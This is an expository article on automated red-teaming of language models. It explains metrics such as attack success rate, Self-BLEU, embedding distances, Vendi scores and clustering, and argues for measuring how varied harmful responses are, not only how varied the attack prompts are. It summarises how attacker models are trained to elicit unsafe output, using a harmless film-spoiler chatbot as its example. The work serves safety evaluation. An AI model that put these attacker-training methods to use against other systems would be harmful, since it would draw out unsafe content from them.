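# Measuring the diversity of harmful responses separately from the diversity of attack prompts

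## Prompts, responses and failures: what red-teaming counts

Red-teaming a language model means writing inputs meant to draw harmful output from it, so that its developers can find and fix failures before other people encounter them. Human testers write these inputs by hand, but their time is expensive, so researchers also train a second language model to write them. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 test prompts in one experiment and 40,000 in another, while their small trial with 16 people produced 100.

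Nobody reads 100,000 results one by one, so published work summarises them, usually by the share of prompts that succeeded and how much the prompts differed from one another. Neither figure measures how much the harmful responses differed. Many prompts can lead to essentially the same response, so a large, varied set of successful prompts may contain only a handful of distinct failures.

### The loop and its success rate

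Automated red-teaming repeats a loop. An attacker (a person, a program or a model) writes an attack prompt, x, and the model under test, called the target model, returns a response, y. A judge gives y a harm score, R(y), and the attempt counts as a success if the score reaches a threshold τ. The judge may be a person, a classifier trained on labelled examples or another language model following written instructions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also mentions simple string matching. In many set-ups, the score goes back to the attacker as a reward, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely.

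Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot and has instructed it never to reveal the ending of a film. The chatbot is the target model, a "harmful" response is any response that reveals an ending, and the judge is the program that checks for this.

After N attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that the judge accepted:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[R(yᵢ) ≥ τ]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it does not. The successful attempts form a set of pairs, S = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : R(yᵢ) ≥ τ}, and every measure of variety below uses texts from S unless stated otherwise. Hong and colleagues define a similar set that holds only the prompts. They use the responses to select those prompts, but not to compute the two diversity measures.

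Papers differ on what counts as one attempt. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, divide successful attacks by all attacks. In one experiment in *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) count the test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reports both success on the first try and success on any of eight tries. These choices greatly affect the reported success rate. If each try has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the same attacker and target model produce a first-try rate of 10 per cent and an any-of-eight rate of about 57 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such differences, which occur within studies as well as between them, often make comparisons of success rates meaningless. They also distinguish the criterion people care about, whether a response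 was really harmful, from the judge that stands in for it, which they say is often highly imperfect. S contains the pairs that the judge accepted, so some of them may be mistakes.

A more basic limit of the success rate here is that it doesn't account for repetition. If 100 of 200 attempts get the cinema's chatbot to reveal an ending, the rate is 50 per cent whether it reveals the same ending every time or 100 different ones. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example. An attacker trained on the verdicts of a general safety classifier may end up producing only prompts that elicit profanity, although the classifier can detect many other kinds of harm. The attacker's success rate could still be very high.

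### Two measures of variety

Most papers use one or both of two measures. The older one, Self-BLEU, measures shared wording. BLEU is a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each text in a collection, using the other texts as references, and averages the results. A high score means a lot of repetition, so authors tend to report 1 − Self-BLEU, which rises with variety.

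"How does the film end" and "How does the film begin" share four of their five single words and three of their four two-word runs, so the choice of n matters. Deng and colleagues use single words, which ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical. Hong and colleagues use runs of two to five words. Self-BLEU compares only wording, whatever the value of n. "Who turns out to be the killer" and "Reveal the murderer's identity" ask for the same thing, but they score as almost unrelated because the only word they share is "the".

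The other measure tries to capture meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero when the vectors point the same way and one when they stand at right angles. For N texts with embeddings e₁ to e_N, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

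D = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), with the sum running over all pairs i < j

N texts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs (28 for eight texts), so the factor in front of the sum turns it into an average. Some papers report the mean similarity, 1 − D, for which lower values mean more variety. Others change the normalisation, as Hong and colleagues do, so their values are not on the same scale as D.

Comparisons of diversity also need to account for the size of the collection. The number of successful prompts changes with the threshold τ, so Hong and colleagues draw 100 random subsets of 100 prompts at each threshold and average the results. Keeping the sample size fixed matters most for Self-BLEU, because each added text is another reference that may happen to match.

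Either calculation works on any set of texts, so it can measure prompt diversity from the prompts in S and response diversity from the responses in S. Measuring response diversity as well takes little extra work, since the responses were already generated for the judge to score.

### Why prompts and responses can differ in variety

A language model's mapping from prompts to responses is many-to-one, so very different prompts can produce the same response. For example, a crossword clue, a quiz question and a request for a geography lesson may all lead to "Mount Everest".

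The mapping is also one-to-many, because the target model normally samples its response at random from a probability distribution set by the prompt, y ~ p(·|x). The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly at different temperatures. The average success rate on a single draw stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more spread out as the temperature rose. A single draw is thus a poor record of what a prompt can elicit, and one prompt may by chance contribute several quite different responses to S, or none.

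Some experiments switch this randomness off. Tava sets the target model's temperature to zero, so that each prompt has, in principle, one response. Even then, response diversity can exceed prompt diversity, since a tiny change in a prompt may change the answer completely. For example, "What is the capital of Austria" and "What is the capital of Australia" differ by two letters, but the correct answers are Vienna and Canberra.

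Prompt diversity and response diversity can therefore be high or low in any combination. The cinema's chatbot supplies an example of each:

| Prompts | Responses | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | "How does the film end?" and "How does this film end?" both yield "The butler did it." |
| Varied | Similar | A request for a poem about the last scene and a question in French both yield the butler. |
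| Similar | Varied | "How does film A end?" yields the butler; "How does film B end?" yields a sinking ship. |
| Varied | Varied | The poem request, about film A, yields the butler; the French question, about film B, yields the ship. |

Hong and colleagues' examples suggest that the combinations occur in practice. They show nine prompts from each of several attackers, with responses from Dolly-v2-7B, an early open model. One attacker earned reward mainly for toxic responses. Eight of its nine prompts ask for the difference between two kinds of people, and the responses also resemble one another. A second attacker earned reward for varied responses as well as toxic ones. Eight of its nine prompts repeat one crude question almost word for word, yet the responses range from advice to buy jewellery to something like a dictionary entry.

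The same paper's test of a chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic output, produced varied prompts with similar responses. Here the attacker earned extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Four of its successful prompts concern becoming a doctor, the life of a Chinese cook, what a child can do for a parent, and college football. Each response thanks the user and then objects to the premise of the question. The toxicity classifier gave these responses probabilities of being toxic between 51 and 94 per cent. A reader might call most of them odd rather than toxic, so the scores may partly reflect the classifier's errors. A measure of prompt diversity would rate the four prompts as varied. All these examples were selected by hand, so they show that the combinations exist but not how common each is.

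### What papers of 2026 measure

Recent work still mostly measures the diversity of attacks rather than responses. Padmakumar and colleagues (April 2026) train a small model to attack other models with a stated goal, such as making the target model produce part of a piece of malware. For each goal, they embed the successful attack prompts and report the mean pairwise cosine similarity. Measuring each goal separately is sensible because otherwise differences in topic between goals would count as diversity of attack. The responses go to a judge or an automatic detector and are not embedded.

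They still acknowledge in their introduction that when a paper does not state its adversarial goals, the extent to which attacks elicit different types of harmful response is "typically not evaluated". Their remedy is to list the goals in advance and report a success rate for each. This is a coarse check on responses. It shows whether the attacker elicited malware and data theft as well as profanity, but two hundred successes under the heading of malware could still be the same twenty lines of code.

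In a May paper, Deng and colleagues have an attacker rewrite prompts in the voice of a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. Their main diversity score is 1 − Self-BLEU over the rewritten prompts, which they chose to match earlier papers. They also add an embedding measure. They subtract the embedding of the most similar unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful prompt, which leaves a vector for the change that turned failure into success, and then average the distances between those vectors. This comes closer to capturing why an attack worked, but it still uses the response only as a label, safe or unsafe. The field's vocabulary can obscure this. Deng and colleagues write that personas can "enrich output diversity", but they mean the attacker's outputs, which are the prompts.

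Tava's measure from November, Attack Diversity Retention, tracks how an attacker's range narrows during training. The attacker writes eight attacks for each harmful behaviour on a list. The measure takes the mean cosine distance between attacks on the same behaviour, sums these means across behaviours, and divides the total by the same attacker's total before training. A value of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has been lost. All valid attacks count, whether or not they succeed; validity depends only on their length and whether the attacker's own message begins like a refusal. The stated concern is that an attacker which repeats itself gives the model in training a narrower range of failures to learn from. That may well be right, but it assumes that the diversity of attacks reflects the diversity of failures, which the measure cannot test. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction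 in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) investigates whether such a loss of diversity could be an artefact of how it is measured, and compares two distances between attacks, one based on embeddings and the other on three-word sequences.

Variants of the same approach differ mainly in what they treat as the unit of an attack. *CoFiBreak* (2026) compares prompt embeddings for pairs that share an intent, a strategy or both, to see how much each contributes to similarity. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the diversity of techniques for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. According to its survey, most earlier attackers of this type aim to succeed with few queries and leave diversity implicit. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI want an attacker that does not collapse into one style, and conclude from qualitative inspection that theirs is strongly diverse.

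Counting the kinds of attack is useful because a developer who wants to train a model to resist attacks needs many kinds to train on, whatever the model would have said in response. This does not justify treating that count as the number of ways the model fails.

### Three meanings of "different"

Measuring the diversity of harmful responses raises a further difficulty, because two responses can differ in their wording, their harmful content, or the weakness in the target model that they come from.

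Two responses can differ in wording but reveal the same ending, such as "The butler did it" and "The murderer was the man who served the drinks." Self-BLEU would score them as far apart. An embedding model should place them closer together, though how close depends on the model. Responses that share nearly every word may also reveal different endings, for example when only the culprit's name changes.

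Researchers can sort content by harm category, using a fixed list of labels such as privacy or hate. *Active Attacks* (2025) builds a diversity measure from category labels, although it applies the measure to prompts rather than responses. Each label becomes a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the cosine distance between two prompts is zero if they share a category and one if they don't. The average distance over pairs is therefore the share of pairs whose labels differ. This measure ignores wording and all differences within a category. Clustering, which groups responses by similarity, gives finer divisions, but researchers must still choose how similar two responses must be to count as the same failure.

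Weaknesses are harder to observe because they are causes, and the text of a response may not reveal them. If the poem request and the French question both get the chatbot to name the butler, the responses share the same content but probably come from two weaknesses: the chatbot breaks its rule in verse, and it breaks its rule in French. If the poem request works for fifty films, the responses differ in content but perhaps come from one weakness, which a single repair could remove. In such cases, neither prompt diversity nor response diversity is enough to determine the number of weaknesses.

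Retraining a target model can give some evidence of whether two attackers find different weaknesses. *Active Attacks* trains target models to refuse the prompts that one attacker found, then tests them with prompts from another. Models trained on its own attacks blocked those of a rival method based on GFlowNets, a technique for sampling varied solutions. When models were trained on the rival's attacks instead, about 30 per cent of the attacks from *Active Attacks* still succeeded. This suggests that its prompts exposed weaknesses the rival's had missed. The test does not identify those weaknesses, and it requires retraining the target model for every comparison, which takes far more computation than measuring the distance between texts.

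## Embedding the responses and scoring their spread

Before calculating distances between harmful responses, a researcher has to decide which responses to keep, how many to collect for each prompt, which text to embed and which embedding model to use. Each decision can raise or lower the diversity score even if the target model doesn't change.

### From successful pairs to vectors

The method starts with S, the set of successful pairs, then runs each successful prompt several more times because responses vary from draw to draw. One participant in the *Beyond One Output* (2026) study had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to look for rare behaviour.

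Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, followed this procedure with marketing briefs. Sixteen models each wrote ten responses to every brief, and an embedding model turned each response into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers then calculated the mean pairwise cosine distance between each model's ten responses to a brief and averaged the results over all briefs.

In red-teaming, some of the repeated responses will be harmless, so the judge has to score each one, and only the harmful ones count. If a prompt succeeds one time in ten, ten attempts yield about one harmful response, which isn't enough to form a pair, and collecting five takes about fifty attempts. Dropping such prompts avoids the extra attempts, but the result then describes only the prompts that work reliably. Averaging within each prompt first, as Bhat and colleagues do, also matters more here.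 Nine harmful responses form 36 pairs and two form only one, so pooling all the pairs would give the most reliable prompts most of the weight.

Embedding the response alone is simplest, but it works badly when the response makes sense only next to its prompt. If an attacker asks the cinema's chatbot "Is it the butler?" and the chatbot replies "Yes", the embedding of "Yes" contains no information about the film's ending.

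Embedding the prompt together with the response solves that problem but makes the measure depend on prompt diversity again. Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding of the joined text points halfway between the embeddings of its two parts. If six prompts unrelated to each other and to the response all produced that same response, each pair of joined texts would be 0.5 apart, even though the distance between the responses is zero.

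A third option is to have another language model summarise the harmful content in a line, such as "names the butler as the killer", and to embed the summary. This removes disclaimers, formatting and most differences in length, but the result depends on how specific the summaries are. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) made a similar choice in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, where they had a language model describe what was unsafe about each request in a dataset and asked for "explains in detail how to embezzle money" rather than "explains how to commit a crime". Summaries as vague as the second phrase would make quite different crimes look identical. The summarising model may also refuse to describe harmful text, or use one sentence pattern throughout, which would make all the embeddings more similar.

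Embedding models have a maximum input length, often a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), and software commonly drops any text beyond it without warning. If two responses share a long introduction and differ only in their last lines, truncation can give them identical embeddings. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance at recognising which model wrote a text began to level off once the embedding models read more than 256 tokens. This is weak evidence that truncation is safe here, because a model's style shows from the first line, while the harmful part of a response may come late.

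Splitting a long response into pieces and averaging their embeddings keeps the later text but dilutes it, so one decisive sentence among forty barely changes the average. Capping the length of the target model's responses causes a similar loss before the embedding step, because a response cut off after its introduction never reaches the harmful part.

Length also affects texts that fit within the limit. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) points out that if every answer on a creativity task is four words long and uses a word like "making" or "writing", the measured similarity may be artificially high. The experimenters therefore reworded their prompts until the models' answers were about as long as people's. Conversely, Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they penalised long prompts. A target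 model that pads its responses could inflate response diversity in the same way, so it is safest to compare sets whose responses are similar in length.

The last choice is the embedding model. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences with known topics. As expected, the measures failed to capture differences in meaning when the embedding model was trained to recognise writing style. Results also varied among three models trained on meaning. With the first model, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics in a set and how evenly the sentences covered them. With the second it was reasonable at both, and with the third it was good on evenness but poor on the number of topics. Anyone reporting response diversity should therefore repeat the calculation with a second embedding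 model. The embeddings can also come from a guard model, a classifier trained to detect unsafe text.

### The sampling baseline

A mean distance of 0.12 between responses to different prompts is hard to interpret on its own, because repeated responses to one prompt differ too. The baseline is the mean distance between responses to the same prompt, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. If the baseline is 0.10, five sixths of the distance remains when the prompt doesn't change. An attacker who wrote a hundred different prompts could have produced nearly the same spread by sending one of them a hundred times.

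The gap between the two numbers has an exact meaning. For vectors of length one, cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance. It follows that, apart from chance variation,

B − W = ½ × (mean squared distance between the prompts' average response embeddings)

A gap of 0.02 therefore measures how far the centre of the response embeddings moves when the prompt changes, but not how the embeddings are distributed around that centre. If one prompt alternates between endings A and B, and another between endings C and D, the two centres could in principle coincide, and the gap would be zero.

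B and W can vary independently. Bhat and colleagues calculated both, although their B compared different models' responses to the same brief. Mistral Large's responses to the same brief varied little but were consistently far from the other models' responses.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. They draw the same number of responses from an original prompt and an altered one, then calculate two sets of similarities, one between responses to the original prompt and one between responses to the two different prompts. They compare the sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, in shape as well as in average. To check whether chance could explain the result, they pool all the responses, then repeatedly split them at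 random into two halves and recalculate the divergence. If few random splits give a divergence as large as the real one, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The test reuses the existing responses, so it needs no further calls to the target model. It has to shuffle the responses, not the similarities, because similarities that share a response are not independent.

A difference can pass such a test without being important. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two trivially different versions of the question. Over 168,700 answers to each version, the model said "Yes" about 87 per cent of the time to one and 95 per cent to the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With enough samples, the responses to almost any two prompts will probably differ significantly.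 The size of the gap between B and W is therefore more informative than a low p-value.

Acharyya and colleagues propose a stricter baseline. The user lists rewordings that should count as equivalent, and a new prompt counts as different only if its responses are far from those of the closest rewording. They developed the method for yes-or-no answers. Each added rewording raises the chance that an estimate will land near the new prompt's by accident and hide a real difference.

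The same idea would work with embeddings if W were replaced by the mean distance between responses to trivial rewordings of one prompt. This version is especially useful when the target model runs at temperature zero, because W is then always zero.

### The topic confound

Responses usually restate the request. If an attacker asks the cinema's chatbot about a hundred films, the responses will mention a hundred titles, and their embeddings will spread out even if the chatbot gives away every ending in the same words. A set of prompts that covers many topics therefore gets a high response diversity score almost automatically. The sampling baseline doesn't correct for this, because a change of topic raises B without changing W.

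One remedy is to compare responses only when their attack prompts pursue the same harmful request, such as "reveal the ending of film A", and then average the scores for each request. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) applies this rule to election questions. Its prompt variations include additions such as "I am a Republican", and it measures the distances between responses for a fixed question, model and date before averaging. Padmakumar and colleagues group attack prompts by goal for much the same reason.

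Comparing within requests takes a lot of data. Fifty requests, with five successful prompts each and five harmful responses per prompt, require 1,250 responses. Requests with fewer than two successful prompts are excluded, so the average covers only the requests for which attacks succeed most easily. The requests also need to be similarly specific, because "reveal an ending" allows far more variety than "reveal the ending of film A".

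The other remedy keeps all the requests together and removes from each embedding the part that the request explains. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI devised a method of this kind for attack prompts. Their attacker would reuse a tactic on a new subject, for example by asking for a satirical opinion piece about one kind of harm and then about another, so the researchers wanted to reward new tactics.

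Their method starts with the embeddings of example attacks, one for each goal in a training batch. A QR decomposition, a standard way of finding perpendicular directions that span a set of vectors, gives a matrix Q whose columns describe the "goal subspace". The projection matrix P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ extracts the part of any embedding that lies in this subspace. Subtracting that part from the embedding φ(p) of an attack prompt p leaves what they treat as its style:

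φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

The attacker writes a sequence of attacks on one goal. The diversity reward for each new attack is one minus the cosine similarity between its style vector and that of the most similar earlier attack, with some further scaling.

In tests on GPT-4 Turbo, attackers trained with this reward reached a style diversity of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for attackers whose reward used the whole embedding. Overall diversity was almost the same (0.14 against 0.15), and the success rate was somewhat lower (79 against 86 per cent). These are averages of three training runs, and the 0.38 figure has an uncertainty of 0.14, so the gain in style diversity is only suggestive. Some gain is also expected, because these attackers were trained to maximise this measure. Beutel and colleagues also read examples and judged that the attackers trained for style diversity produced more varied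 text.

Beutel and colleagues did not test this method on responses. Extending it to them would mean building P from the embeddings of the harmful requests and subtracting the projection from each response's embedding. Suppose two requests are unrelated, and each response's embedding is 0.8 times the direction of its own request plus 0.6 times a direction that the two responses share. The responses' cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so their cosine distance is 0.64. After the subtraction, only the shared part remains and the distance is zero, because all of the original distance came from the topics.

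The extension has some problems of its own:

- An embedding of 384 numbers has only 384 independent directions. The same number of unrelated requests would span the entire space, and the subtraction would leave nothing. Removing only a few main directions, or only the response's own request, avoids this.
- The harmful content may overlap with the request. If the request already mentions a murder and a butler, the subtraction also deletes much of what makes the response a leak.
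- What remains is short, and cosine distance ignores length, so small differences grow. Two responses that share the 0.8 part but are otherwise unrelated lie 0.36 apart before the subtraction and 1 apart after it. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable, and W needs recalculating in the same way as B.

Given enough successes per request, the comparison within requests is the safer choice, because it leaves the embeddings as they are.

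### Six prompts and six responses

Suppose six dissimilar prompts all get the chatbot to leak something about one film, so the topic is constant. Two responses that leak the same fact are near-copies, 0.05 apart, and two that leak different facts are 0.85 apart. Six responses form 15 pairs.

If five responses name the killer and the sixth reveals that the detective dies, there are ten close pairs (distance 0.05) and five distant ones (0.85). The mean distance is (10 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.85)/15 = 0.32. If six responses to equally varied prompts instead form three pairs of near-copies, with each pair leaking a different fact, there are three close pairs and twelve distant ones, and the mean is 0.69.

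The 0.32 mean also depends heavily on one response. If the judge wrongly accepted the sixth response, the correct mean is 0.05. Responses accepted by mistake may well differ from the true successes, so even a few can make a repetitive set look varied.

Now suppose that three responses name the killer and three reveal the detective's death. The six close pairs and nine distant pairs have a mean distance of 0.53. Six responses that all lie 0.53 from one another have the same mean but contain no near-copies. The mean depends only on the sum of the distances, so it can be the same whether responses repeat within groups or are evenly spread.

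Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance performs poorly in practice. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how unrelated the topics were. A good measure should rank the resulting sets correctly by diversity. The average rank correlation for mean pairwise distance was roughly half as high on this text as on simulated vectors, and they advise against using it. The best measure overall was Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings and had an average correlation of 0.88. This ranking of measures may not hold for harmful responses, which often run to several paragraphs, because the test used only single sentences.

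### The Vendi score

Su and colleagues' second choice for general use was the Vendi score, which averaged 0.77 on the same text. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. The calculation starts from a similarity matrix K, a table with a row and a column for each of the n responses. The entry for each pair is their cosine similarity, so the diagonal is all ones. Dividing the matrix by n gives eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ that are never negative and add up to one, like a set of proportions. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

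V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing

The eigenvalues are easiest to interpret when the responses form groups of identical texts and the groups have nothing in common. Each group then gives one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the responses. Two equal groups give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. Six unrelated responses score 6, and six identical ones score 1. Five identical responses and one unrelated one score 1.57 rather than 2, because unequal group sizes lower the score.

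For the two groups of three in the film example, the similarities are 0.95 within a group and 0.15 between groups. The eigenvalues after division by six are:

- (1 + 2 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.15)/6 = 0.558
- (1 + 2 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.15)/6 = 0.408
- (1 − 0.95)/6 = 0.008, four times

Their entropy is 0.851, so V = 2.34. For six responses all 0.53 apart, every similarity is 0.47. The largest eigenvalue is again 0.558, because here it depends only on the average similarity. The other five eigenvalues split the remainder equally, at 0.088 each, which gives an entropy of 1.397 and V = 4.04. The two sets have different Vendi scores even though their mean distance is the same.

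The two groups score 2.34 instead of 2 partly because small differences in wording add slightly to the score. This excess can grow with the size of the set. With 300 responses in each group and the same distances, the score would be 3.20, although the chatbot would still leak only two facts. Equal sample sizes therefore matter here, as they do for Self-BLEU.

A different version of the score reduces the problem. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the definition to a family of scores of different orders. The version of order 2 is 1/Σλᵢ², and squaring makes the tiny eigenvalues from near-copies almost vanish. It gives 2.09 for the six responses in two groups and 2.16 for the 600. The three measures compare as follows:

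| Six responses | Mean distance | Vendi score | Vendi score, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five near-copies and one apart | 0.32 | 1.88 | 1.48 |
| Two groups of three | 0.53 | 2.34 | 2.09 |
| Three pairs | 0.69 | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| All 0.53 apart | 0.53 | 4.04 | 2.85 |

The last two rows show that the choice of order can change a ranking. The even spread ranks above the three pairs on the ordinary score but below them on the score of order 2.

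Friedman and Dieng found that average dissimilarity ranked one molecule generator among the most diverse in a benchmark, while the Vendi score ranked it last. The generator had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the clusters differed from one another, which kept the average dissimilarity high. They also scored sets of five captions for the same image, using shared wording as the similarity. Captions by five people scored 4.88 on average. Five captions from a captioning model with a standard search method scored only about three, equivalent to about three distinct captions.

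The Vendi score still depends on the similarity function, and random text can score very highly. Like the mean, it can also rise simply because the prompts cover more topics. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) showed this with an image generator and up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts named the animal, the ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of kinds, even though the prompts had supplied that variety.

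Their conditional version corrects for the prompts. It multiplies the similarity matrix of the outputs, entry by entry, by that of the prompts. It then subtracts the entropy of the prompt matrix from the entropy of the result and takes the exponential of the difference. In the animal experiment, this score rose clearly when the prompts asked for just "an animal", but only slightly when they named the animal. Jalali and colleagues also tested it on 20,000 short stories written by Llama 2 at each of four temperatures. The score rose steadily from 45.4 at the lowest temperature to 49.6 at the highest.

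For red-teaming, the correction would use the similarity matrix of the harmful requests rather than that of the attack prompts. With six completely unrelated attack prompts and one response to each, the prompt matrix has only zeros off the diagonal. Multiplying by it erases every similarity between responses, so the conditional score is exactly 1 whatever the responses contain. If all six prompts pursue the same request, every entry in the request matrix is 1 and the conditional score equals the ordinary one. With several unrelated requests, the conditional score equals a weighted geometric mean of the Vendi scores within each request, so it generalises the within-request comparison.

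The conditional score needs large samples. In Jalali and colleagues' image tests, the full version had not settled at 25,000 samples, while a truncated approximation and the order-2 version settled a little before 15,000. A researcher with a few hundred harmful responses would do better to calculate an ordinary Vendi score within each request, using the same number of responses each time.

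## Grouping responses into distinct failures

A developer can't tell from a mean distance of 0.53 or a Vendi score of 2.34 which failures to repair. To find out, the developer has to sort the harmful responses into groups and treat each group as a distinct failure. The number of groups depends on the rule for deciding when two responses are the same, so a count is hard to interpret without that rule.

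### Clustering the embeddings

Clustering algorithms group responses by the distances between their embeddings. With k-means, the researcher first chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each response to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k groups however many distinct failures the target model has, so a researcher who sets k to ten cannot cite the ten groups as evidence of ten distinct failures.

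A common remedy is to try many values of k, the number of groups, and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score. Each response's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the other members of its own group and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. An average near 1 indicates tight, well-separated groups. Choosing k this way makes the number of groups depend on the data, but a response alone in its group scores zero by convention, which can favor merging rare failures into larger groups.

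K-means can also hide a rare failure inside a common one. It is designed to minimise the total squared distance between responses and their group's centre, and large groups dominate that total. Suppose 600 responses name the killer, half in one standard phrasing and half in another, and one response reveals that the detective dies. Responses with the same phrasing are 0.05 apart in cosine distance, those with different phrasings are 0.10 apart, and the detective response is 0.85 from all the others. With k = 2, giving the detective response its own group gives a total of 45.0. Splitting the killer responses by phrasing and adding the detective response to one half gives a lower total, 31.5, so minimising the total hides the second leak.

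Agglomerative clustering starts with every response in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. In the same example, a threshold of 0.3 merges the two phrasings and leaves the detective's death as a separate failure. Each group counts as one failure, so a failure seen once counts as much as one seen 600 times. But if the judge wrongly accepts ten harmless responses that are unlike each other and everything else, each forms its own group and the count rises by ten.

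The researcher also has to define the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses their closest members, which can create chains. Twenty responses, each 0.1 from the next, may form one group even if the first and last have nothing in common. Complete linkage uses the most distant members, so no two responses in a group are further apart than the threshold. Average linkage uses the mean distance and falls between the two.

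Density-based clustering finds crowded regions separated by sparse ones. HDBSCAN, a widely used version, keeps groups that persist as the required density changes, and the user sets the minimum group size. It labels responses in sparse regions as noise and doesn't assign them to a group, so a failure seen only once is normally not counted.

The minimum cluster size can exclude much more than single responses. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to queries that succeeded against Llama-3-70B, with a minimum cluster size of 15, so a kind of query that succeeded 14 times could not form its own cluster. One setting of the attacker produced 14 clusters, and a more aggressive setting, which had more successes, produced 24. The two settings covered a comparable range of harm categories, so the extra clusters were mostly finer divisions. These clusters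 contain queries, but having more responses could inflate a count of distinct failures in the same way, so comparisons should use equal numbers of responses.

A reasonable compromise is to count the groups with at least two members and list the single responses separately for a person to read. The number of single responses can also be used to estimate the chance that the next response will show a new failure. If 12 of 300 responses are each the only example of their failure, the Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 12/300, or 4 per cent. The estimate assumes independent draws, so it works best with one response per prompt.

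### The effective number of failures

A raw count gives a group of one the same weight as a group of 500. Two common measures take account of group size. If p is the share of responses in a group, and the sums run over all groups, they are

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p²

The effective number is the number of equally large groups that would have the same entropy. Three equal groups give 3, while groups with shares of 5/6 and 1/6 give 1.57. The earlier six-response example had these same shares but a Vendi score of 1.88. Grouping the near-copies first removes the excess, which is due to differences in wording.

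The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two responses drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different failures. It is 0.28 for shares of 5/6 and 1/6, and 0.67 for three equal groups. The index increases more slowly as the number of groups grows. It is 0.90 for ten equal groups and only 0.95 for twenty. Dividing 1 by (1 − index) converts these two values back to the number of groups, 10 and 20.

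The shares partly reflect the attacker's habits. An attacker that keeps reusing one successful prompt enlarges one group and lowers the effective number, even if the target model has many other failures. If one failure accounts for 90 per cent of the responses and ten others account for 1 per cent each, the effective number is only 1.74, although a developer still has eleven failures to examine. Evaluations should therefore report the raw count beside the effective number.

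### How the threshold changes the count

Suppose six prompts about one film produce these responses:

- A: "The butler did it."
- B: "It was the butler."
- C: "The butler poisoned her."
- D: "The detective dies."
- E: "The detective is shot dead."
- F: "The widow sells the house."

Let A and B be 0.05 apart, and C 0.20 from both. D and E are 0.15 apart. F is 0.60 from each of the butler responses, and every other pair is 0.85 apart. Agglomerative clustering then gives the same groups with any of the three linkages:

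| Threshold | Groups | Count | Effective number | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 | 6.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | AB, C, D, E, F | 5 | 4.76 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | AB, C, DE, F | 4 | 3.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | ABC, DE, F | 3 | 2.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | ABCF, DE | 2 | 1.89 | 0.44 |
| Above 0.85 | ABCDEF | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The count stays at three groups over the widest range of thresholds, which is a reason to prefer three. Real responses may not have such a clear gap, in which case the count may fall steadily as the threshold rises. The wide range also doesn't show whether the three groups suit the purpose, since someone who considers the murder method a separate spoiler would want C apart from A and B.

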